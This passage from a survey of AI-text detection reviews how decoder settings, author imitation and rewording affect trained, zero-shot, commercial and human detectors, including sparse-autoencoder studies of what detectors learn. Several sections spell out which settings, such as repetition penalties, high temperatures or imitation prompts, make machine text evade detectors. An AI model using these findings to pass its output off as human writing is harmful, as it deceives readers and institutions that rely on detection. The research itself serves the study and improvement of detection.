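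Before the analysis, Kirichenko found 6,955 words that page layout had split with hyphens and passages that text extraction had duplicated, all in human documents. Ninety-nine DeepSeek texts began by addressing the client who had supposedly ordered the article. Kirichenko corrected most of these defects, but 10 human documents still contained duplicated passages.

A classifier given only the name of each text's source reached a median AUROC of 1.0000, because the human texts came from publications and the machine texts from model interfaces. Results on this corpus therefore cannot show whether a detector recognises the author or the source. A classifier using only four layout features reached a median of 0.9775, while one using only text length scored 0.4364, which is worse than guessing.

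Kirichenko avoided this problem in the main experiment by comparing machine texts only with other machine texts. The same model wrote about the same task twice, once from a neutral brief and once from a brief that asked it to avoid typical features of machine writing. Four methods then scored the results:

| Method | Change with the second brief | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Index of style and layout features, 0–100 | −1.77 | More human |
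| Trained classifier, probability of "machine" | −0.094 | More human |
| Average surprise per token under a language model | +0.114 | More human |
| Language model acting as a judge, 0–100 | +0.52 | More machine-like |

All four changes were statistically significant, although the judge's was very small and the classifier's came from only a third of the tasks. The methods therefore gave conflicting results for the same instruction, even though a machine had written every text.

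Layout explains part of the disagreement. In the index, style features shifted the texts 1.67 points toward machine-written, while layout features shifted them 3.44 points toward human-written. A version of the index without layout features shifted 2.03 points toward machine-written. The classifier's shift also disappeared without layout features (+0.017, consistent with zero).

The software that prepares a text can change the verdict. In one case, Kirichenko removed the emphasis markers from a document. The processed text stayed the same, character for character, but the software now separated headings from prose at a different point, which changed the layout counts. Every classifier the test applied to switched from a confident "machine" verdict to "human".

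## What happens when the decoder changes

Anyone who runs a language model can change its decoder without retraining the model. A detector that relies on statistical patterns left by one decoder may then fail, even though the model is the same.

### Two studies of GPT-2

Solaiman et al. and Ippolito et al. both tested how well detectors trained on text from one decoder work on text from another, using the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Solaiman et al. fine-tuned RoBERTa and tested it on 510-token passages, while Ippolito et al. fine-tuned BERT and used 192-token passages. Both set k to 40 for top-k sampling. For nucleus sampling, Solaiman et al. varied p between 0.8 and 1, while Ippolito et al. fixed it at 0.96. The table gives accuracy on test sets that are half human and half machine text.

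| Detector | Trained on | Tested on untruncated | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Untruncated | 98.2% | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa | Top-k | 50.6% | 99.3% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa | Nucleus | 96.1% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| BERT | Untruncated | 81.7% | 47.8% | 63.7% |
| BERT | Top-k | 43.8% | 90.1% | 57.1% |
| BERT | Nucleus | 78.4% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| BERT | Equal mixture | 72.2% | 88.7% | 74.2% |

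Solaiman and colleagues found the same pattern with the largest GPT-2. A RoBERTa detector trained on that model's top-k text scored about 99% on top-k text and 50% on untruncated text. A detector trained on the model's nucleus text scored between 94% and 97% on text from every decoder and every size of GPT-2.

The top-k detectors' errors were systematic, although an accuracy of 50% could also result from random guessing. RoBERTa's 99.3% accuracy on top-k text means that it mislabelled at most 1.4% of the human passages. If the human half of the test stayed the same, its 50.6% accuracy on untruncated text means that it caught fewer than 3% of the machine passages and labelled nearly everything as human.

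The decoder mattered more than the size of the generator in these tests. A RoBERTa detector trained on top-k text from the smallest GPT-2 lost about 10 points on top-k text from the largest, which has 12 times as many parameters. It lost about 47 points on text sampled without truncation from the same small model.

Training on untruncated text was less damaging, at least for small generators. RoBERTa trained on untruncated text from the 774-million-parameter model scored 98.5% on top-k text from the smallest GPT-2, but only 66.2% on top-k text from the largest. Small models probably make mistakes that remain detectable after truncation.

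### Scores below chance

BERT's 43.8% is worse than guessing. On a balanced test set,

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of machine passages flagged − share of human passages flagged)

so an accuracy below 50% means that the detector flagged human passages more often than machine passages. At 43.8%, the difference is 12.4 percentage points.

Ippolito and colleagues also report the average probability that each BERT detector assigned to "machine-generated". This average should be close to 50%, because half of the passages were machine-generated.

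| Trained on | Tested on untruncated | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untruncated | 38.3% | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Top-k | 14.5% | 60.9% | 27.9% |
| Nucleus | 48.9% | 49.2% | 51.7% |

All the test sets share the same human passages, so we can put bounds on the top-k detector's average score for each class. On top-k text, the human and machine averages add up to 121.8%. The machine average cannot exceed 100%, so the human average was at least 21.8%. On untruncated text, the two averages add up to only 29.0%, so the machine average was at most 7.2%. The detector therefore gave human passages, on average, at least three times the probability it gave untruncated machine text.

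According to a graph caption in the paper, the top-k detector mistook machine text for human text more often than the reverse, but an average of 60.9% suggests the opposite.

Ippolito and colleagues suggest that poor calibration may explain the poor transfer. Calibration is probably only part of the problem, because changing the cut-off would not help a detector that rates human text as more likely to be machine-generated than machine text.

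### Why training on nucleus text transfers

On many simple measures, human text lies between top-k text and untruncated text. In the Llama measurements described earlier, the lexical diversity score MTLD was 51.0 for top-k text at k = 10, 94.6 for human text and 121.4 for untruncated text.

Suppose a detector uses only this score and trains on human and top-k text. It might put its cut-off halfway between their scores, at 72.8, and label anything lower as machine-generated. It would then label untruncated text as human, because that text scores even higher than human text. If the detector trained on untruncated text instead of top-k text, it would put its cut-off at 108.0, label anything higher as machine-generated, and mistake top-k text for human text.

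Nucleus sampling with a high p produces text much closer to the human average (83.7 at p = 0.95), so simple counts separate it poorly from human writing. BERT must have relied partly on other features that text from other decoders may also contain. This explanation fits the results, but neither study identified those features.

RoBERTa's success has a simpler explanation. Solaiman and colleagues varied p between 0.8 and 1, so their nucleus training set ranged from substantial truncation to almost none and was already a mixture of decoders. The BERT results are better evidence for nucleus sampling itself because p was fixed. They also show its drawback, since the nucleus detector scored 79.1% on top-k text, while the specialised detector scored 90.1%.

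### Thirty-seven settings of a newer model

Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B and a much wider range of decoders. They fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa detector for each of 37 settings and tested it on all the others. The table averages accuracy over the settings of each type, and the last row gives results for a detector trained on a mixture of all 37.

| Trained on | Temperature below 1 | Untruncated | Temperature above 1 | Repetition penalty | Top-k | Nucleus |
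|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Untruncated | 88% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 92% | 87% |
| Temperature above 1 | 52% | 61% | 95% | 88% | 54% | 52% |
| Repetition penalty | 57% | 70% | 98% | 96% | 60% | 57% |
| Top-k | 95% | 89% | 68% | 76% | 95% | 95% |
| Nucleus | 93% | 77% | 61% | 65% | 89% | 93% |
| Mixture | 96% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 96% |

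Detectors transferred well among low temperatures, top-k and nucleus sampling, which all favour probable tokens. They also transferred well between high temperatures and repetition penalties, which both push the model towards less probable ones. They transferred poorly between these two groups. Much of the text generated at high temperatures is nonsense, so a detector trained on it can succeed by recognising nonsense and will then label fluent machine text as human.

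The nucleus row looks much worse than in the GPT-2 studies, but it averages six detectors trained with p from 0.3 to 0.95. At p = 0.3, the text is very repetitive and far from human writing. Dubois and colleagues report that detectors trained on text generated with settings usually recommended for quality, including values of p close to 1, did well on text from most decoders.

The untruncated row is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. BERT trained on untruncated GPT-2 text scored 47.8% on top-k text, while the corresponding detector here scored 92%. The two experiments used different generators, detectors and human texts, and the human texts here may have been easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to decoding.

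### When machine text looks more human than human text

Zero-shot detectors are not trained on any decoder's output, but they still rely on machine text being more predictable than human text. Dubois and colleagues tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT under favourable conditions, using the generator itself and its chat version as the scoring models. The table gives the AUROC for some of the settings.

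| Decoder setting | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 0.992 | 0.920 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 0.919 | 0.842 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.968 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Eta sampling, mildest setting | 0.767 | 0.780 |
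| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 0.016 | 0.477 |

At a temperature of 1.1, Binoculars ranked the human text as more machine-like in 98% of pairs. A detector with one threshold cannot use this reversed order. Binoculars labels low scores as machine-generated. Suppose human passages score between 0.95 and 1.05, ordinary machine passages around 0.75, and machine passages written with a repetition penalty around 1.2. A threshold of 0.9 catches the ordinary machine passages but misses all the penalised ones. Raising it to about 1.2 to catch those would also flag every human passage.

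Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold, so that very high scores also count as evidence that a machine wrote the text. This would help Binoculars with the most extreme settings, but it might also flag human writing that is unusually hard to predict. A second threshold cannot help where human and machine scores overlap, as Fast-DetectGPT's did completely with a repetition penalty of 1.05.

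Readers would easily spot much of the text generated at high temperatures. Text generated with the mild repetition penalty is more concerning because it can be mostly readable. One sample, a computer-science abstract, reads fairly normally apart from oddities such as the invented word "constraintigraph".

Across the decoder settings, AUROC had almost no correlation with how far the decoder moved the model's probabilities from their original values. Severe truncation, for instance, changes the probabilities greatly but makes text easy to detect. The best predictors of failure were how uncertain the scoring model's predictions were on the text (a correlation with AUROC of −0.91 for Binoculars) and how much the two scoring models' predictions differed (−0.85).

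When Dubois and colleagues compared only the order of the settings, perplexity had a correlation of −0.94, nearly as strong as the −0.98 for uncertainty. They conclude that perplexity is a weaker predictor, citing a correlation of −0.46, but that measure assumes a linear relationship, and a few settings had perplexities in the thousands. Predictability therefore still explains most of the failures.

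### Decoder settings in RAID

RAID covers fewer decoders but many more generators. Dugan and colleagues generated text from 11 models with greedy decoding and untruncated sampling, and repeated both with a repetition penalty of 1.2 for the open models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts, then measured the share of machine texts it caught.

Greedy text was easier to detect than untruncated text, with or without the penalty. The penalty reduced detection rates by up to 38 percentage points under either decoder. The next table lists the best and worst results on news articles for the five detectors most accurate on news.

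| Detector | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Originality (commercial) | 100%, ChatGPT, untruncated | 14%, MPT, greedy with penalty |
| RADAR | 100%, GPT-2, greedy | 40.3%, Mistral, untruncated with penalty |
| Binoculars | 100%, GPT-4, greedy | 0.1%, Mistral, untruncated with penalty |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100%, GPT-4, greedy | 0%, MPT, untruncated with penalty |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 100%, GPT-2, greedy | 6.7%, GPT-4, untruncated |

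The generator changes along with the decoder, so these pairs do not measure the effect of the decoder alone. But at a 5% false positive rate, a detector that scored texts at random would catch about 5% of machine texts. Binoculars caught 0.1% and Fast-DetectGPT caught none, so both scored the machine articles as more human than many real ones. Dubois and colleagues found the same reversal for Binoculars with different generators and scoring models.

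Repetition penalties are less common in recent chat models, so failures this severe may be rarer in ordinary use. Such failures still matter for open models, whose users choose their own decoder settings.

### Training on several decoders

The obvious remedy is to train a detector on text from many decoders. Solaiman and colleagues found that a mixed training set improved transfer to other sampling methods and to text from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. In the BERT results, however, the mixed detector was within 1.4 points of the specialised detector on top-k text but 7.1 points behind on nucleus text and 9.5 behind on untruncated text. Its average score across the three decoders was 78.4%, slightly below the 79.6% of the detector trained only on nucleus text.

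Mixing worked much better for Dubois and colleagues. Their mixed detector reached at least 95% accuracy on every setting. When they mixed only the settings whose vocabulary statistics were close to human ones, average accuracy was 94%, but it fell to 87% at a temperature of 1.2 and 80% at 1.3. The training data for that detector contained no nonsense, so it missed some of the machine text that readers would most easily recognise.

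The same idea barely helped the zero-shot detectors. Dubois and colleagues replaced the main scoring model's predictions with an average over all 37 decoder settings. With top-k sampling at k = 1,000, Binoculars improved from 0.636 to 0.680, but with a repetition penalty of 1.05 it rose only from 0.071 to 0.099. Even with averaged predictions, the detector still uses a single threshold and classifies surprising text as human.

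Zellers and colleagues had already tried a form of mixed training when they added articles from a smaller Grover to the training set, which raised detection accuracy from about 50% to 78%. The defender in that test does not know that the target generator used a p of 0.96, so the researchers chose p at random between 0.9 and 1 for each added article. Accuracy approached the 92% of their main test as target articles made up more of the set. Both generators were versions of Grover trained on the same news, so this was a fairly easy transfer. In a harder test, a Grover detector trained on Grover's articles identified news written by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy.

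Training a detector on several decoders does not guarantee that it will work on a new model. According to Dugan and colleagues, OpenAI trained its GPT-2 detector on text from three decoders, yet the detector caught only 6.7% of GPT-4's untruncated news articles.

### Changing the human texts

Dubois and colleagues also tested their mixed detector after replacing the human-written BBC News articles in the test data with news from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Average accuracy fell to 72%. If the detector still identified about 96% of the machine texts, it must have labelled roughly half of the human articles as machine-generated.

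They conclude that the detector was mostly overfitting the human texts it had trained on. Only about a tenth of those texts were news, which may have made the problem worse.

This result also casts doubt on the successful transfers between decoders. A detector could learn to recognise its human sources and label everything else as machine-generated. It would then do well on any decoder, as long as the human text in the test came from the same sources. The two GPT-2 studies also kept their human source fixed, so this shortcut could explain the cases where transfer was good, but not the failures, in which the detectors labelled unfamiliar machine text as human.

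### Evidence that the decoder hardly matters

Zhan, He and colleagues (2023), in *G3Detector*, reached the opposite conclusion about decoders. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 10,000 human-written texts from a German–English translation dataset and 10,000 translations by T5. They then tested the detector on translations, summaries and dialogue generated by T5 and BART, both text-to-text models.

The detector caught between 95.6% and 99.8% of machine texts under beam search and nucleus, top-k and typical sampling. Typical sampling keeps tokens whose surprise is close to the average under the model's predictions. For a given model and dataset, changing the decoder changed the detection rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues conclude that sampling strategies cannot significantly change the patterns in machine text or deceive detectors.

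The tasks probably explain much of this stability. A translation or summary has to follow its source, so the model often has one strong candidate for the next token, and different decoders produce much the same text. Their outputs can differ more in an open-ended story or article.

The test was also easier because Zhan and colleagues did not try untruncated sampling, high temperatures or repetition penalties. Dubois and colleagues found that detectors transfer well among low temperatures, top-k, nucleus and typical sampling too, so the two sets of results are compatible. The broader claim that no choice of decoder can make a detector fail is false.

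The source of the human text again made a larger difference. The detector correctly labelled 98.4% of the human texts in the translation data and 99.8% of the legal texts, but only 83.9% of the medical texts.

### Decoder changes with GPT-5

Changing the decoder still affects detection of text from newer models. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5 write scientific abstracts while they varied the temperature, the nucleus threshold and a frequency penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. The older zero-shot detectors did noticeably worse as the penalty increased, while Uncertainty and Uncertainty++, which Guo and colleagues built around the least probable tokens, remained fairly stable.

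The strongest competitors were Lastde, which measures how token probabilities fluctuate along a passage, and its sampling-based version, Lastde++. In the main test on GPT-5 abstracts, Uncertainty led Lastde by 0.04 in AUROC and Uncertainty++ led Lastde++ by 0.03. The average leads across decoder settings were larger, at 0.07 and 0.12.

Guo and colleagues attribute this stability to their use of entropy, which depends on all the model's predictions at a position, not only on the token chosen. Their other results suggest that scoring only the least probable tokens may matter more. In a test on Reddit posts, removing entropy from Uncertainty++ lowered its average AUROC by less than 0.01, while scoring all tokens lowered it by 0.07. That test did not vary the decoder, so it doesn't show which part of the method provides the stability.

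## What detectors learn beyond simple statistics

The failures described so far might come from weak detectors. A large network processes words in order, so it could learn to detect loose arguments or contradictions. If the best detectors do that, shallow cues matter much less.

### What BERT adds to word counts

The comparison by Ippolito and colleagues supports this objection. Fine-tuned BERT was 9 points more accurate than the word-count classifier on top-k text and about 20 points more accurate on nucleus and untruncated text, where word frequencies were least informative.

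Unlike a word-count classifier, BERT scores a passage differently if its words are shuffled, so it can use order and context, such as whether a phrase recurs or a pronoun fits the name before it. Some of BERT's lead over logistic regression may still come from word counts, because BERT can respond to combinations of counts, such as those that reflect a narrow vocabulary, while logistic regression only adds up weighted counts.

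Ippolito and colleagues concluded that detection cannot be fully solved without "complex sequence-based understanding". The gap between BERT and simpler detectors supports "sequence-based" better than "understanding", because BERT also recognised two-token texts from unprompted top-k sampling, which contain almost nothing to understand. They also cite doubts about whether BERT builds a semantic understanding, and recommend giving detectors a better understanding of the world. The extra cues did not transfer to other sampling methods either, since BERT trained on top-k text did worse than guessing on text sampled without truncation.

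### Looking inside a detector

A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list, in which only a few entries are active at a time. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

where x is the original activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, hᵢ are the entries of the new list, and λ sets the penalty for using many entries. Each entry, or feature, tends to respond to something a person can name.

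*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors trained on 610,000 English texts from the COLING-2025 competition. The first was a logistic regression on more than 930 style features, such as punctuation and parts of speech. The second was Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, fine-tuned as a detector. The third was a logistic regression on autoencoder features from Gemma before this fine-tuning. The table gives their F1 scores.

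| Test data | Style features | Fine-tuned Gemma | Features of original Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 0.779 | 0.980 | 0.910 |
| COLING development test | 0.731 | 0.868 | 0.942 |
| COLING final test | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.922 |
| RAID | 0.735 | 0.893 | 0.917 |

Fine-tuned Gemma beat the style features by 0.20 on familiar data but by only 0.03 on the final test. Much of what it learned in fine-tuning was evidently specific to its training texts. The original Gemma's features did better on all three unfamiliar sets. This is good evidence that human and machine text differ in ways that style counts don't capture and that carry over to new sources.

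Those differences can be shallow, however. The most influential feature in the third detector responds to stock phrases that chat models use when declining to answer personal questions. When the autoencoders were not adjusted to the detection data, the top features included ones that respond to HTML attributes and software licence text.

Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on academic peer reviews, and all of them were nearly perfect. Even the style features reached an F1 above 0.99, which made the researchers suspect a flaw in the data. They then trained autoencoders on the fine-tuned detector itself. The table lists some of its most influential features and the number of reviews in which each was active.

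| Feature | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold heading | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

To check that the detector used these features, they had a language model reword passages to remove one feature at a time. The changes in the detector's score matched the features' estimated importance fairly well for peer reviews (rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81) and less well for the competition data (0.36 to 0.62).

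The descriptions may make the features look simpler than they are. A language model writes each description from examples and can miss a condition that all the examples share. For example, a feature described as responding to one word might respond to it only in a certain context. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions were at least somewhat too broad.

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) interpreted the original Gemma's features by amplifying them one at a time while the model wrote and observing how the text changed. Feature 8264 alone detected text from GPT-3.5 and later GPT models almost perfectly, and amplifying it made the text repeat the same ideas. Amplifying other useful features produced long-winded introductions or overconfident claims. These habits are closer than punctuation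 counts to what a reader would call style.

A feature's effect on writing may differ from what activates it. Amplifying feature 3608 made sentences more complex, yet one of the texts that activated it most was a how-to article that degenerated into a list of bare numbers up to 90. A person who read such texts concluded that the feature detects misplaced technical-looking characters.

Kuznetsov and colleagues also looked for features that respond to text length or odd punctuation and found little overlap with the features most useful for detection. They counted only features that reacted consistently across several kinds of human text. They found none for repeated line breaks, even though GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost every text in the collection, so their check could have missed other shallow cues.

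### Features that reverse

Feature 3608 and another of the most general features worked for most recent generators but fell below chance on some older ones. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such reversals in text that imitates a particular author. They further trained three small open models on books by seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, then had each model continue 30-token openings from other passages. They also asked four larger models to imitate bloggers from a few sample posts.

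Their main tests used seven zero-shot detectors. The table gives the AUROC for four of them, with ordinary ChatGPT text for comparison.

| Detector | ChatGPT, ordinary | GPT-4o, blogs | Llama 3.1 8B, books | Phi-4, books | Qwen3 4B, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Lastde | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
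| Entropy | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

With imitation, Fast-DetectGPT went from almost perfect to almost always wrong, while entropy improved from worse than guessing to fairly useful. Imitation did not always have this effect, and Fast-DetectGPT still scored 0.99 on blog posts by Qwen2.5 72B.

Gao and colleagues call this the feature-inversion trap. To find the feature responsible, they represented texts by GPT-2's activations and searched for the direction w, of length 1, that minimises

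Σ (w · v_G)(w · v_S)

Here v_G is the difference between a machine text and a human text in ordinary writing, and v_S is the same difference in imitative writing. If machine text is 2 units above human text along w in ordinary writing and 3 units below it in imitative writing, the product is −6. The w that gives the minimum is therefore the direction in which the difference reverses most strongly.

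A search like this will tend to find some reversal in the texts it uses, so a better test is whether the direction also predicts detector performance on other texts. Across 45 other combinations of source and generator, the gap between human and machine text along w had rank correlations above 0.77 in absolute value with the AUROC of six of the seven detectors. The correlation for Entropy was weaker, about 0.6, and had the opposite sign.

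Gao and colleagues think the feature reflects diversity. Ordinary machine text is less varied than human text, but their imitations could be more varied and less coherent. If so, the imitations show the same reversal that high temperatures and repetition penalties cause, but for a different reason.

Imitation may not be the only cause. The three small models had no chat training, and the lack of it alone makes text less predictable. The human passages came from famous books that the scoring models may have memorised, which would make the passages look machine-written. The trap is also best established for zero-shot detectors. Trained detectors can do well on imitations if their training data includes them, though Gao and colleagues found that this ability carried over poorly to other kinds of text.

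### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Commercial detectors are the best evidence that a trained detector can generalise. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, and on matching sets written by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models. For comparison, it also tested an open RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text. The error rates in the table use a cut-off of 0.5. The ranges cover the four generators, and the AUROC ranges also cover the genres.

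| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.998–1.000 |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.960–1.000 |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.984–1.000 |
| GPT-2 detector | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 0.40–0.78 |

The GPT-2 detector labelled nearly everything as machine-generated. On news, its AUROC was below 0.5 for all four generators, so the cues it had learned in 2019 were slightly worse than chance at separating human from machine text. Originality.ai ranked the passages well, but the cut-off of 0.5 was too high for some of them. With a cut-off chosen for each genre on the same data, it missed less than 5% of machine-generated passages in every category.

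Some of these results may overstate how well the detectors work. Half the human passages came from novels, and some of the old novels contained no full stops, which no machine version would reproduce. The companies could also have used the human texts in training, since they came from public collections. But the commercial detectors did nearly as well on news and blogs, so missing full stops cannot explain most of their success.

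Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products on newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It removed titles and headings so that the detectors could not rely on them. Of 495 human passages published before 2022, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When the models wrote from a short, plain prompt, each detector missed at most 1% of their passages.

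The detectors missed more machine-generated text when the models imitated a particular author from five sample passages. Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29%. Commercial detectors therefore seem better at recognising a model's default style than at recognising that a machine wrote the text. Kuznetsov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from studying features.

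Imitated fiction was the easiest kind to catch, with 1% to 5% missed, whereas the zero-shot detectors had failed badly on imitated novels. The two studies used different generators and detectors. Epoch AI prompted large chat models, while Gao and colleagues retrained small ones. Pangram does not use perplexity, and its developer says it repeatedly retrains the detector on difficult examples to reduce false positives.

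Other audits are less favourable. FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026) reports that a simple change to the language model left commercial detectors unable to distinguish its text from human writing. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues found many false positives when they tested a wide range of detectors on social web text. Low error rates on edited prose and product reviews may not hold for online discussion.

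Together, the audits show that some commercial detectors have learned cues that work across many genres and current models. The audits do not identify those cues, because the detectors are proprietary and the auditors could see only their verdicts.

### What experienced readers notice

People can explain their judgements, though perhaps not completely. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid five freelancers who often write with language models to judge 300 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, and some of these were reworded or written to avoid detection.

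The majority vote of the five was wrong on one article. Of the automatic detectors in the study, only Pangram came close. Four people who rarely or never used models for writing were close to guessing. In the first round, they caught 57% of machine articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Experience seems to matter more than careful reading, which fits the modest results of the student raters in Ippolito and colleagues' study.

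Russell and colleagues sorted the experienced readers' explanations by the clues they mentioned.

| Clue | Share of explanations | Typical sign of machine writing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", or lists of exactly three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No errors, few dashes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
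| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounds like the article |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |

A program could count the most common clues. One reader noticed recurring names, and about two-thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles did include an "Emily" or a "Sarah". Originality and unnatural quotations are harder to count and may partly explain why the readers did better than open detectors.

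Readers who depended on one kind of clue failed much as narrow classifiers do. One relied heavily on vocabulary but didn't know which words were typical of Claude. When the machine-generated articles came from Claude, this reader caught only 80% of them and flagged 30% of the human-written ones. Another took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and caught 17% of o1-pro's articles, which contained both. The majority vote avoided these failures because the readers looked for different clues.

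Some of the articles in the test were easy to detect. The researchers generated the GPT-4o and Claude articles at a temperature of zero, which exaggerates a model's habits. Binoculars caught all of the unaltered GPT-4o articles too, but only 73% of those by o1-pro.

The clues the readers wrote down explained only part of their skill. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guidebook based on those clues, its detection rate rose from 71% to 76% and its false positive rate from 7% to 9%.

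### Content, origin and truth

In *Decoupling Content and Expression*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a text's ideas can reveal a machine author when its wording does not. They collected human texts, human texts polished by a model, machine texts, and machine texts reworded to sound more human. The task was to identify the last two groups, in which a machine had supplied the content.

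Fast-DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the texts as written. When a language model first rewrote each text in plain, concise language, which removed much of its style, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Combining the two scores gave 0.855. For finding only the machine texts that nobody had reworded, the original wording gave a higher AUROC (0.86) than the plain version (0.74).

This is evidence of a cue beneath the surface wording, but not of understanding. Bao and colleagues apply Fast-DetectGPT, which still measures predictability, to a simplified account of the ideas. It could therefore misclassify machine text with unusual ideas or human text with commonplace ones.

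Even a perfect test of origin would not establish whether a text is true. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found that detectors based on style could identify machine-written text but failed to separate true machine text from false. The same model and decoder can write "the council approved the plan" or "the council rejected the plan" with nearly the same statistical traces. A detector could tell which one is true only by checking what the council did. For this reason, Schuster and colleagues recommend models that verify facts explicitly, as Ippolito and colleagues note.

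## Why detectability and quality come apart

When people and classifiers judged text from the same decoders, the text that fooled people most often was the easiest for a classifier to catch. Text that is harder for a classifier to detect is therefore not necessarily better, even though human writing is the standard for both detectability and quality.

### Human judgments by decoder

Ippolito and colleagues had people judge 300 passages, half from the web and half from GPT-2. The GPT-2 passages came in equal numbers from the three decoders in their BERT tests. Each rater first saw 16 tokens and rated the passage as definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine, or definitely machine. The excerpt then grew in steps to 192 tokens, and the rater guessed again at each step.

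Crowdworkers were right only about half the time, even on the full passages. The researchers then tested 22 university students, after first walking them through ten examples as a group. The students were right 71.4% of the time overall. The table compares their accuracy on full passages with that of the BERT detectors.

| Decoder | Students | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus | 77% | 81% |
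| Untruncated | 71% | 79% |

The students made only 74 to 87 judgments of machine text per decoder, but the gap between top-k and nucleus sampling is probably real. Half of each score comes from human passages, so a 13-point gap means the students' detection rate was roughly 26 points higher for nucleus passages than for top-k passages, a difference of about three standard errors. The gap between nucleus and untruncated sampling could easily be due to chance. Ippolito and colleagues describe a trend in which people get better at detection and classifiers get worse as the decoder can choose from more unlikely words. Their results support a contrast between top-k and the other two decoders, but not a steady trend across all three.

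"Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled" attributes the contrast to differences in what people and classifiers notice. A decoder that allows unlikely words sometimes picks one that leads to a contradiction or a strange claim. Students caught a passage generated with nucleus sampling that called Atlanta the information hub of "the nation's capital", but the classifier missed it. Top-k sampling makes fewer such errors, but it uses common words slightly too often. Someone reading a single passage wouldn't notice one extra pronoun per hundred words, but BERT could detect the pattern because it had learned from hundreds of thousands of passages.

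People can notice a distortion in word use if it is large enough, as the experienced readers did with chat models' favourite words.

Fooling a rater is also only a proxy for quality. Nobody asked the students whether a passage was interesting or well written, and a dull passage can easily pass as human. The students also mistook some human passages for machine text because removing the web formatting had garbled them.

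### Readers' ratings of Grover's articles

Zellers and colleagues measured quality more directly by having crowdworkers rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: human news, Grover news, human propaganda and Grover propaganda. Three people scored each article for style, content and overall trustworthiness, with 3 as the highest score. For the propaganda, Grover wrote new articles from the originals' headlines and other publication details instead of editing the original text, then rewrote the headlines.

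Average trustworthiness was 2.19 for the human propaganda and 2.42 for Grover's version, a statistically significant difference. For ordinary news, Grover's articles scored lower than the human ones, even though the model and decoder were the same. The Grover detector could identify the model's news articles with about 92% accuracy. The paper gives no separate detection figure for propaganda, but the decoder should have left the same traces there.

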